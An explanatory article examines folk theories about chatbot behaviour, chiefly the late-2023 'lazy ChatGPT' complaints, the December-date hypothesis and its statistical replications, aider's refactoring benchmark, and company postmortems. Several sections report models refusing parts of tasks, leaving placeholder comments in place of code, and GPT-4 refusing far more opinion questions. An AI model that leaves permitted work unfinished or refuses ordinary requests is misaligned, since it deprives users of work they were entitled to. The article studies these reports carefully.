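# Folk hypotheses about chatbot behaviour and what happened when people tested them

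## What is a folk hypothesis about a chatbot, and what must be known to judge one?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are computer programs that answer typed messages in fluent prose, and their users have come up with many theories about why the answers vary. According to one, ChatGPT writes shorter answers in December because it has learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. According to another, a chatbot gives a fuller answer when the user promises it a tip. According to a third, chatbots miscount the letters in a word because they read text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

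All three are folk hypotheses, explanations of a chatbot's behaviour that spread among users before anyone has tested them properly. The term borrows from research on "folk theories", people's informal explanations of software whose workings they cannot see. Much of the early work dealt with social media. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users and recorded ten folk theories of how the site chose what to show them. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, point out that a folk theory is good enough for users if it helps them get what they want, even if it isn't provably correct. Scholars disagree about how much a folk theory has to explain. DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *The Algorithm and the User*, list four definitions, which differ over causality among other things. A folk hypothesis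 always names a cause, so people can test it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker, and includes theories held by researchers.

### Three claims in one theory

A folk hypothesis usually makes three claims at once: that a certain behaviour occurs, that changing a named factor while holding everything else constant changes the behaviour, and that a proposed reason explains why the factor has this effect.

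| Theory | The behaviour | The factor | The reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | ChatGPT cuts its answers short | The date in the prompt | The model learned from people's writing that work slows before the holidays |
| Tips | Answers fall short of what the chatbot can produce | A promise of money | Human writing links reward with effort |
| Letters | Chatbots miscount letters | The way the software splits a word | The model never receives the single letters |

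The December theory shows how easily evidence for one claim can be mistaken for evidence for another. In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, simplifying its answers or handing the work back to them. The evidence was mostly testimony. The trade publication CIO Dive quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, whose informal testing suggested that the complaint "may be true", and OpenAI acknowledged the reports. Rob Lynch, a developer, then changed the date that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received with each request. Its answers were about 5% shorter for December than for May, according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*. If that result is sound, the date affects length, but the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT had become lazier since the autumn. Nor could it confirm the idea, which TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* credits to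 Mollick, that the model learns the habit from people.

Each of the three claims can be true or false without settling the others. ChatGPT might have become lazier for a reason unrelated to the date; Mollick's remark dates from November, before a December date could have had any influence. The date might change the length of answers by too little for users to notice. The effect might also be real even if the popular explanation, that the model has learned to take a holiday, is wrong. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the text in the training material might be less detailed in December than in May. He also thought the difference was small enough to be chance, in which case there would be no effect for the third claim to explain.

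### How a chatbot produces an answer

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, which *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes as a mathematical model of the statistical distribution of tokens in a vast body of human text. Tokens are the units that the model reads and writes, and each is a word, part of a word, or a single character. A program called a tokenizer splits the incoming text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The tokenizer for gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI has released openly, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The model uses the numbers so far to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The finished answer is called a completion.

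The software usually picks each token partly at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which favours the most likely token, and a temperature of 2 gives 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which makes the other two more likely than before. Each pick affects the ones after it, so two completions of the same prompt can differ greatly in length if one opens with a plan and the other goes straight to the work. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular samples somebody sees. A user who compares Monday's answer with Tuesday's has one sample from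 each day.

The user's message normally follows a system prompt, text that instructs the model and that the user often never sees. The system prompt may include the date. A language model has no clock, so it can respond to today's date only if the text it receives indicates what that date is. In OpenAI's guide to the prompt format of gpt-oss, the opening message has one line for the "Knowledge cutoff", the point at which the training text ends, and another for the "Current date". In the guide's example these are June 2024 and 28 June 2025. The December theory can be true only if the model receives a line like the second one, or some other clue to the date in the conversation.

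System prompts can also change answers far more directly. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt for one of its models, tells Claude to keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise" and to give a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. If a company added a sentence like that, users would see shorter answers the next day from the same model. Companies do revise these prompts. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows Anthropic's published prompts, notes that the page for the model Haiku 4.5 has an original prompt from October 2025 and an updated one from January 2026.

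Companies replace the model as well. A model snapshot is a fixed, dated version, and the date often appears in its name, as in OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview or Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. Two snapshots can unintentionally behave differently. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI said during the laziness complaints that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and different refusal behaviour. Earlier in 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had found large changes in ChatGPT's accuracy on some tasks within three months. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) counts their study among the early warning signs. Anyone who compares answers from May and December without fixing the snapshot may be comparing two models.

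Most people use a model through a chat product, either a website or an app. Developers can also reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send text and receive the completion. Through the API, a tester can name the snapshot, write the system prompt and send the same request hundreds of times. In the product, the company decides most of this. Anthropic explained on its documentation page *System prompts* that Claude's apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation, and that updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the API. A newer version of the page drops the date example and adds that some chats use unpublished versions of the prompt. The API is therefore well suited to testing whether a date changes an answer, but poorly suited to testing whether the product got lazier, because the people who complained were using the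 product, where other text preceded their questions.

### Why human-like theories seem plausible

People often explain chatbots in human terms because they lack other ones. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, found that people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and used words such as "thinking" instead. In focus groups for *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026), users built their theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning", experimenting with the chatbot and drawing analogies with familiar objects. People seem to attribute a kind of mind to the system even when they recognise that it is statistical, as participants did in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025). They also do this with programs that do not converse. For *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*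 (2025), Di Lodovico asked 20 people to explain pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and they ascribed "mental states" to it.

Folk hypotheses can have better grounds than habit, though, because models learn from human text and can pick up regularities in how people write. If people who mention December tend to write less, a model that has learned the pattern could continue a December prompt with less text. This explanation doesn't require the model to be tired or want a break. Wording does make a difference in other cases. Zaharia told CIO Dive that both professors and schoolchildren have written about physics, so a prompt that asks for a professor's voice steers the model towards the more advanced text and can give measurably better results. In 2023, Semafor stated that ChatGPT "definitely works better" when told to "take a breath", but it gave no measurements.

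All this makes an effect of dates or tips possible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect should be or in which direction. If Lynch's December answers had been longer, people could have explained that just as well by the rush to finish annual reports and meet year-end deadlines before the holidays. An explanation that could fit either result gains little support from the one that occurred. The letter-counting theory starts from a fact about the software rather than a likeness to people, but a true fact about how a program works can still be the wrong explanation for a particular mistake.

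### Telling an effect from chance

Because of sampling, answers vary in length even when the prompt is the same, so a tester needs a way to tell a real effect from this random variation. In an invented example, a tester sends the same request five times with a May date in the system prompt, and the answers are 260, 380, 400, 420 and 540 tokens long.

The mean, or average, is 400 tokens. The standard deviation measures how widely single answers scatter around the mean. To calculate it, the tester squares each answer's distance from the mean (140, 20, 0, 20 and 140), adds the squares to get 40,000, divides by one less than the number of answers, and takes the square root, which gives 100 tokens. The standard error measures how far the average of a sample this size typically lies from the true average, the one that endless repetition would produce. It equals the standard deviation divided by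 the square root of the number of answers, here 100/√5, or about 45 tokens. Collecting more answers leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged and shrinks the standard error, but halving the standard error takes four times as many answers.

The tester then repeats the exercise with a December date and gets a mean of 380 tokens, which is 20 tokens (5%) shorter, with the same scatter. Because both averages are uncertain, the standard error of the gap is larger than that of either average. With *n* answers for each date, it is 100 × √(2/*n*), or about 63 tokens when *n* is five, which is much larger than the 20-token gap.

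The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the date had no effect. Here it is about 0.75, so about three in four such experiments would show a gap of 20 tokens or more even if the date did nothing. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the theory has a 96% chance of being true, and it has no bearing on whether the proposed reason is right.

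Statistical power is the chance that a test of a given size will detect an effect that really exists. If the true gap is 20 tokens, power depends on how many answers the tester collects:

| Answers for each date | Standard error of the gap | p-value if the observed gap is 20 tokens | Power if the true gap is 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 tokens | 0.75 | 6% |
| 200 | 10 tokens | 0.046 | 52% |
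| 400 | 7 tokens | 0.005 | 81% |

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%, which in this example takes nearly 400 answers for each date. With 200, two careful testers running the same experiment on the same model could disagree about half the time on whether the result was significant, even though the effect is real. A tester who sent five requests for each date and found nothing would have learned almost nothing, since a test that small misses a true gap of 20 tokens about 94 times in 100. These figures use the normal curve, which is only approximate for five answers.

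## Had ChatGPT really become lazier in late 2023?

From late November 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had stopped finishing its work. One reported that it refused to fill in a CSV file. According to CIO Dive, Mollick's informal tests seemed to support the complaint, though he thought ChatGPT could still do the tasks. Users called it lazy when it stopped short, refused part of a task or left placeholders instead of finished work. Testers can count each of these behaviours, but most early posts gave only examples.

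OpenAI replied in early December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change was not intentional, and that it was investigating. In another post, it explained that such differences can be subtle and affect only some prompts, which makes them hard to detect and fix.

The date of 11 November rules out a new model arriving in the last week of the month, but not an earlier change. The first snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview, is dated 6 November, so users may have started using a changed model early in the month and taken two weeks to compare their experiences. OpenAI's statement also covered only the model, not the system prompt or the software around it.

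### What might have caused the complaints

GPT-4 Turbo was the obvious possible cause. OpenAI reported in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to it by 25 January. The figure covers developers, not ChatGPT users, but it shows how quickly many developers came to compare a new model with their memory of an old one.

Others suspected that OpenAI was saving money, since a model does a fresh round of computation for every token and shorter answers therefore cost less. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) describes an earlier, widely viewed claim, from the summer of 2023, that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save computing time and cost. OpenAI denied that claim, and in effect rejected the same explanation again when it called the later change unintentional. OpenAI did have a motive to cut costs, but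 it had the same motive in months when nobody complained.

It is also possible that nothing had changed except what people noticed. During the summer debate, Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought it more likely that users were seeing more of the flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Random variation would give them plenty to see. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot cuts one answer in ten short and never changes. Someone who sends ten requests a day will get three or more short answers on about 7% of days, or roughly once a fortnight. Among 100,000 such users, about 7,000 have a day like that on any given date. If a few hundred of them post about it, and others reply that they have noticed the same thing, the result looks like a sudden decline. (The theory that the model was responding to the December date came later.)

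Posts alone can't separate these explanations. Somebody had to give the models the same tasks and count the failures.

### A benchmark for lazy coding

Paul Gauthier develops aider, a program that lets a language model edit a programmer's files. He built a test for laziness and described it in aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*. His existing benchmark of 133 Python exercises was of little use because GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of them. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, so he made a new benchmark consisting only of refactoring tasks.

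A script searched nine popular open-source Python projects for long functions inside a class, which is a bundle of related functions and data. The function could make up no more than half of the class, and its code could not refer to the object it belonged to, so that a model could move it out without rewriting it. The script found 89 suitable files. In each task, the model must make the function free-standing, keep its name and update any calls to it. Most of the work is copying a long stretch of code that is already in the prompt. A human reader would understand a comment such as "…include original method body…" just as well, but a computer can't run it in place of the missing code.

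A program then checks that the edited file is valid Python and that the function is outside the class. It also counts the elements of the function's code. If the model has replaced the body with a comment, the count drops and the task fails. The class must still exist and be smaller by about the size of the function. Gauthier concedes that a pass doesn't prove the refactoring correct.

With aider's usual edit format, SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, gpt-4-1106-preview scored 20% and wrote lazy comments on 12 of the 89 tasks. Gauthier then had the same snapshot write its edits as unified diffs, a common format for listing code changes that puts a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each new one. The model's score rose to 61%, and it wrote lazy comments on 4 tasks.

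The score and the count of lazy comments measure different things. A score of 20% means about 71 failures, and lazy comments can account for at most 12 of them. The new format produced about 36 more passes but removed lazy comments from only 8 tasks, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from edits that aider could apply without error. The model could also have dropped code without leaving a comment, which the size check would catch but the comment count would miss. Gauthier reports that the score and the comments correlate well. The jump from 20% to 61% is much too large to be chance, but the fall from 12 tasks with lazy comments to 4 is less clear, with a p-value of about 0.06 on an exact test that treats the two runs as separate samples.

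Gauthier suspects that diffs help because a program normally reads them, so the model writes fewer of the informal notes people leave for each other. He did not test this explanation separately. He also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, which worked far less well than the new format, and emotional appeals, which lowered the scores. The same fixed snapshot of the model left much more or much less work undone depending on the answer format the software required. This result fits Mollick's impression that the system could still do the tasks.

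### Did later snapshots do better or worse?

Gauthier ran the same 89 tasks on four snapshots of GPT-4:

| Snapshot | SEARCH/REPLACE blocks | Unified diffs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (gpt-4-0613) | 26% | 59%, with a ceiling of 72% |
| November 2023 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 20% | 61% |
| January 2024 (gpt-4-0125-preview) | Better than November | Worse than November |
| April 2024 (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09) | 34% overall; see below | 34% overall; see below |

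The first two rows are the most relevant to the complaint because they compare GPT-4 before and after GPT-4 Turbo arrived. In the old format, the June snapshot scored 6 points higher, but with 89 tasks the standard error of that gap is also about 6 points. In the new format, the November snapshot scored 2 points higher. Neither difference shows that GPT-4 had become lazier.

The comparison may be unfair to the June model, though, because it could process only about 8,000 tokens at once. 28% of the files were too long for it, so it could not have scored above 72%. Its 59% on the full set works out to about 82% on the files that fit, well above the November model's 61% on the full set. But those files are shorter and so probably easier. A fair test would compare both models on only those 64 or so files.

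On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview, which it said completed tasks like code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement gave no measurements. Gauthier concluded the opposite in aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, but his results were mixed. The January snapshot did worse than November's with unified diffs and better with the older SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. Developers who used something like the older format may have seen an improvement, and OpenAI may have tested similar prompts. Those who had already switched to diffs would have seen a decline. Gauthier's overall judgement gives more weight to unified diffs because both models did best with them, which is reasonable for someone choosing a model for aider but doesn't show that OpenAI's fix failed everywhere.

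The April snapshot, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, scored 34%. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) calls it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin. The November model's 61% supports that claim but its 20% does not, so the comparison again depends on the edit format. On the 133 ordinary exercises, the April model scored 62% and the other GPT-4 models scored between 63% and 66%. Even the largest of those gaps is smaller than its standard error of about 6 points. Users might have noticed a large difference between the snapshots when working with long files, but would hardly have noticed one on short coding problems.

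All of these runs went through the API, so they can't settle what people saw in ChatGPT itself.

### The earlier study of drift in GPT-4

Users who believed ChatGPT had got worse could already point to a Stanford and Berkeley study from that summer. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study came out before GPT-4 Turbo, so it can't confirm the winter complaints, but it shows how hard it is to say whether a newer snapshot is worse.

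One result closely resembles laziness. When asked whether a number was prime and told to think step by step, GPT-4 gave answers averaging 638 characters in March but 4 in June, because the June snapshot skipped the steps and gave only the verdict. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The same thing happened when it had to count "happy" numbers, which lead to 1 if one keeps replacing the number with the sum of its squared digits. Its answers shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 35%. GPT-3.5's answers became longer and more accurate on both tasks.

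GPT-4 also refused more opinion questions, answering 98% of 1,506 poll questions in March and 22% in June. For GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the change was random. When they ran the same version twice, 3% of the opinions it gave changed for the March version and 7% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that readers were confusing capability with behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that companies repeat, shapes how the model responds to a given prompt and can change that behaviour without removing the capability. They also found that in the first version of the study all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime, while the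 June model called nearly everything composite. On their account, neither model could test for primes, and only the default guess had changed, from prime to composite.

Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from that mixed set. The March model's 84% can't show that it was testing for primes properly, although it seems to refute the critics, since a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out all such numbers to exclude shortcuts. On a set built like Chen and colleagues', calling every number prime unless it ends in 5 or an even digit would also score about 84%, though the match with the March model's score may be a coincidence.

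The criticism of the coding test is simpler. The researchers sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 programming problems straight to an automatic judge, and 52% passed in March but 10% in June. The June snapshot had put formatting marks around its code for display in a chat window, and the judge couldn't run the code with them included. The first version of the study didn't check whether the code itself was correct. The revised version removed the extra text, and the pass rate then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With 50 problems, that rise is borderline evidence of improvement, but it certainly isn't evidence of lost ability. The prompt had asked for the code only, so the June model did follow the instruction less well, and a program that relied on the old format would have broken.

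The distinction between ability and behaviour is only a limited defence of OpenAI. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the company acknowledged in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most metrics had improved. Laziness is also a complaint about behaviour, and a user who gets an empty table is no better off because the model could have filled it in. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effect on users can be much the same as if the model had lost the ability. Their criticism does show that a fall in a score does not necessarily mean the model has lost ability, or even that it is doing less work.

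### A later attempt to measure laziness

Ma and Liu (2025) tried to measure laziness directly in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave three prompts to GPT-4o (a later OpenAI model) and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first was a multi-part question about quantum mechanics, the second asked for 8 to 10 challenges in aligning AI with human values, and the third asked for a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o listed 5 challenges and wrote 326 words of the essay, while DeepSeek's model wrote 130.

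They then added a system prompt that told the models to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. GPT-4o's essay grew to 988 words and DeepSeek's to 712, and they concluded that the models can write at length but often don't. However, they also raised the temperature from 0 to about 0.7, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the temperature. On the list of challenges, GPT-4o's answer shrank from 299 words to 269.

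The paper calls laziness pervasive, but its published table has only five rows, each for one model and one prompt. The table shows that a model can fall far short of an explicitly requested length, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. It also includes no older model for comparison, so it can't show whether chatbots had become lazier. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that human raters may have rewarded short answers during training.

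### Complaints that companies later confirmed

Since then, two companies have investigated complaints of decline and found real faults, which makes it harder to dismiss such complaints as selective noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces reports about Claude from August and early September 2025 to three bugs. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too. Another bug could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could exclude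 the most probable token when the model chose the next one.

So one user could have a bad week while another saw nothing unusual, and both could be reporting accurately. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

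Anthropic had to explain another decline in April 2026, and this time bugs were only part of the answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to its products:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
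- On 16 April it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The API was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded in a note, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that the complaints had rested on real problems and that the models were not to blame. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it chose the lower reasoning setting to increase speed and make users' usage limits last longer, knowing that its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence. It announced the change in the product. Users who suspected a deliberate trade-off were partly right, although the model was the same.

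When users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex complained in autumn 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large problem. The team did find slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and could make an answer switch language mid-sentence. Results also got worse when the software had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room. A growing share of sessions involved such summaries, so users' own habits were part of that change.

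This evidence weakens two arguments for dismissing the complaints: that OpenAI had not updated the model, and that users' experiences disagreed. It doesn't show that OpenAI had a similar fault in November 2023, but the company's acknowledgement and its January release aimed at laziness make a real problem more likely than the posts alone would.

Tests showed that GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in code on 12 of the 89 tasks that Gauthier had chosen because they provoke this behaviour. They did not show whether ChatGPT had become lazier. That would have required sending the same requests through the product many times in both October and late November, which none of these tests did.

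## Do chatbots write less when told it is December?

When OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the laziness complaints on 8 December, one user offered an early version of the December theory in the replies, wondering whether language models "get seasonal depression". The user suggested that a model that receives the date and imitates people might be less useful in winter, because about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. The same user added that people may find it hard to judge how well a complex system performs. The version that spread was about holidays. According to Science Times (2023), a user called Mike Swoopskee pointed to people's habit of putting off bigger projects until the new year.

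A model that imitates winter gloom should also write less in January and February, whereas one that imitates the run-up to the holidays should return to its usual length after them. Both versions of the hypothesis predict shorter answers in December, and somebody tested that prediction first.

### Lynch's test

Rob Lynch posted his result on 11 December. He had repeatedly sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request through the API, asking it to code a machine learning task without libraries (ready-made code that programmers normally rely on). One system prompt gave the month as May and another gave it as December. In the post, which Willison quoted on his website, Lynch reported 477 completions for each month, with a mean length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. The unit was characters, according to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*. A t-test gave a p-value below 2.28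 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 4.4 million.

A t-test divides the gap between two averages by the standard error of that gap and converts the ratio into a p-value. Lynch did not post the scatter of his answers, but his other figures imply it. If he used a two-sided test, which counts a gap in either direction, and his p-value was close to the limit he gave, the gap was about 5.17 standard errors. The rest follows:

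- The gap is 4,298 − 4,086 = 212 characters, or 4.9% of the May average.
- The standard error of the gap is 212 / 5.17 = 41 characters.
- The standard deviation of single answers is 41 / √(2/477), or about 633 characters.
- The effect is 212 / 633, or about 0.33 standard deviations.

With a standard error of 41, the 95% confidence interval for the gap, or the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 132 to 292 characters. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of Lynch's result, at least if his completions were independent.

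The effect would still have been hard to notice in everyday use. If lengths roughly follow a bell curve, someone who compared one May answer with one December answer would find the December one shorter about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### The objection to the t-test

The first attempt to repeat the experiment came almost at once. According to the Ximalaya Technology Team, a user collected 80 answers for each month with ChainForge, a program for comparing prompts, and got a p-value of about 0.089. The team doesn't name the user, who was probably Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. On 12 December, Arawjo posted that he "still" couldn't reproduce Lynch's result, now "at N=240".

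Arawjo thought a possible reason was that the lengths of the answers did not follow the bell-shaped normal curve. He had checked this with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how badly a sample fits that curve. He concluded that a t-test could not compare the means and that ChatGPT had no "seasonal affective disorder".

The observation about the lengths may well be right, but it does not invalidate Lynch's test. With samples this large, a t-test needs the average length, rather than the individual lengths, to roughly follow a normal curve across many repeats of the experiment. By the central limit theorem, average lengths over many independent answers come close to a normal curve even when the individual lengths do not.

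Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, shows how quickly this happens. It is 0 for a normal curve and 2 for the waiting times between random events, where most waits are short and a few are very long. Averaging *n* answers divides the skewness by √*n*, so with 477 answers a skewness of 2 shrinks to about 0.09. Subtracting another average that is about equally lopsided removes most of the remaining skewness.

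Non-normal data can make a t-test unreliable when the samples are small or a few very large values dominate the average. They can also distort very small p-values, so the difference between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 400,000 is not reliable. But even with ordinary skew, chance would not easily produce a gap of more than five standard errors. The Shapiro-Wilk test can't show whether the t-test is reliable here, because with a few hundred answers it detects departures from normality that make no practical difference to a t-test.

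If the objection were correct, it would also apply to the replication with 80 answers per month, which used a t-test too. Other tests avoid the issue. The Mann-Whitney test ranks all the answers by length and checks whether one month's answers tend to rank higher. A permutation test shuffles the month labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

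Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo ran a test suited to non-normal data and found no difference in length, but doesn't name the test. This result is better evidence against the theory than the point about normality. However, it comes from Arawjo's own set of answers, so it can't show that Lynch miscalculated.

### What the failed replications could have detected

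How much a failed replication counts against Lynch's result depends on the replication's power, which we can estimate from his figures. With *n* answers for each date, the standard error of the gap is 633 × √(2/*n*), which is 100 characters when *n* is 80. At that size, the observed gap must be at least 196 characters, or 1.96 standard errors, to be significant. If the true gap is 212, that will happen only slightly more than half the time.

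| Answers for each date | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | Power if the true gap is 212 | Power if the true gap is 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 characters | 196 characters | 56% | 26% |
| 120 | 82 characters | 160 characters | 74% | 37% |
| 240 | 58 characters | 113 characters | 96% | 63% |

The last column uses the bottom of Lynch's confidence interval, because his own estimate of 212 may be too high.

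The run with 80 answers per date could establish little, because it had a 44% chance of missing an effect as large as Lynch's. Its p-value of 0.089 corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard errors, or 170 characters if the scatter was like Lynch's. The Ximalaya account doesn't give the direction of the gap. If the December answers were shorter, the supposed failure was close to the original result, and a result like it is about four times as likely if the true gap is 212 characters as if there is no gap.

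The strength of the second run as evidence depends on what Arawjo meant by N=240, which his post doesn't specify. He may have meant 240 completions for each date, since Lynch used N for the size of each sample, but he could also have meant 120 for each. With 120, the experiment would have missed Lynch's estimated gap of 212 characters about one time in four. A null result would then be only mild evidence against that estimate, since it is less than four times as likely if there is no effect as it is if the estimate is right. With 240, a null result would be more than 20 times as likely if there is no effect, which would make it strong evidence against a gap of 212. Even then, the experiment would miss a gap of 132 more than a third of the time.

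So Arawjo's experiments did not justify his conclusion that there was no effect, but they did give a reason to doubt that Lynch's number would hold up elsewhere. Both men could also have reported their results correctly if their experiments differed in some way, such as the wording of the request. Semafor repeated the 5% figure without mentioning that anyone had failed to reproduce it.

### One prompt and two months

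The argument about the normal curve drew attention away from larger weaknesses in Lynch's design. One was that he used a single coding request. Repeating it 477 times for each month gave a precise measure of the gap for that request, but little evidence of how the date affects a letter, a summary or even a different programming task.

GPT-4 was sensitive enough to wording for this to matter. *Can We Count on LLMs?* tested it on simple tasks with definite answers, such as counting the elements in a list or multiplying two numbers, with enough trials to detect real differences. Seemingly trivial changes to the prompt, or to the kind of numbers used, produced large differences in accuracy. The paper's subtitle refers to the "fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of assuming that results for particular test items hold for the whole class the items came from.

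Testing only two months causes a separate problem. If each month's name shifts the average length a little for reasons unrelated to holidays, December has an even chance of producing shorter answers than May, and with enough completions any such gap becomes highly significant. If Lynch had tested all twelve months, December would have had only a 1 in 12 chance of coming last by luck. He would also have seen whether the answers got longer again in January, which would help distinguish the winter version of the hypothesis from the holiday version. A prompt with no date could have shown whether December shortened the answers or May lengthened them.

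He also tested only one model snapshot. His post names only "gpt-4-turbo", which at the time meant gpt-4-1106-preview. The result may not hold for the models before or after it.

Finally, length is only a proxy for what users had complained about, which was missing code and refused tasks. A difference of 212 characters is perhaps five lines of code, and a program could be that much shorter because it leaves out a necessary step, has fewer comments or solves the problem more neatly. Lynch did not report checking whether the December programs were less complete or worked less often.

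### Every date in a year

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date from 1 January to 31 December 2024. The models ranged from 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 120 billion, in the larger version of gpt-oss. The researchers changed only the date in the system prompt and checked that none of the test questions depended on the date.

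They also removed the random variation that troubled Lynch and Arawjo. For multiple-choice questions, they looked up which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, without generating any text. For longer answers, they fixed the starting point of the random number generator. When they repeated a date, they got identical results, so any difference between two dates came from the date itself.

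Every model's scores changed with the date:

| Task | Average gap between the best and worst dates | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 percentage points | 6.1 points |
| School mathematics problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Short programming tasks | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

These gaps look large partly because they compare the two most extreme dates out of 366. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point. Still, moving the date by one day could change how the models ranked. Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU and the larger gpt-oss second when the date was 26 June 2024, but they swapped places when it was 27 June, a difference that no theory about holidays or seasons would predict.

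The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year and 42% to those that changed. The date probably affects these answers because, when two options are nearly tied, a small change anywhere in the prompt can change which one the model picks. In longer answers, an early change in wording leads to a different continuation, which fits the larger gaps for mathematics and code.

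When the researchers tried six wordings of the system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy varied as much as it had across the dates. When they left the date out, every model's multiple-choice accuracy fell within the range it had shown over the year. Lynch may have observed the same sensitivity to prompt changes, since changing the month changes the prompt, and a changed prompt gives a somewhat different average.

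### Could a December dip still be hiding?

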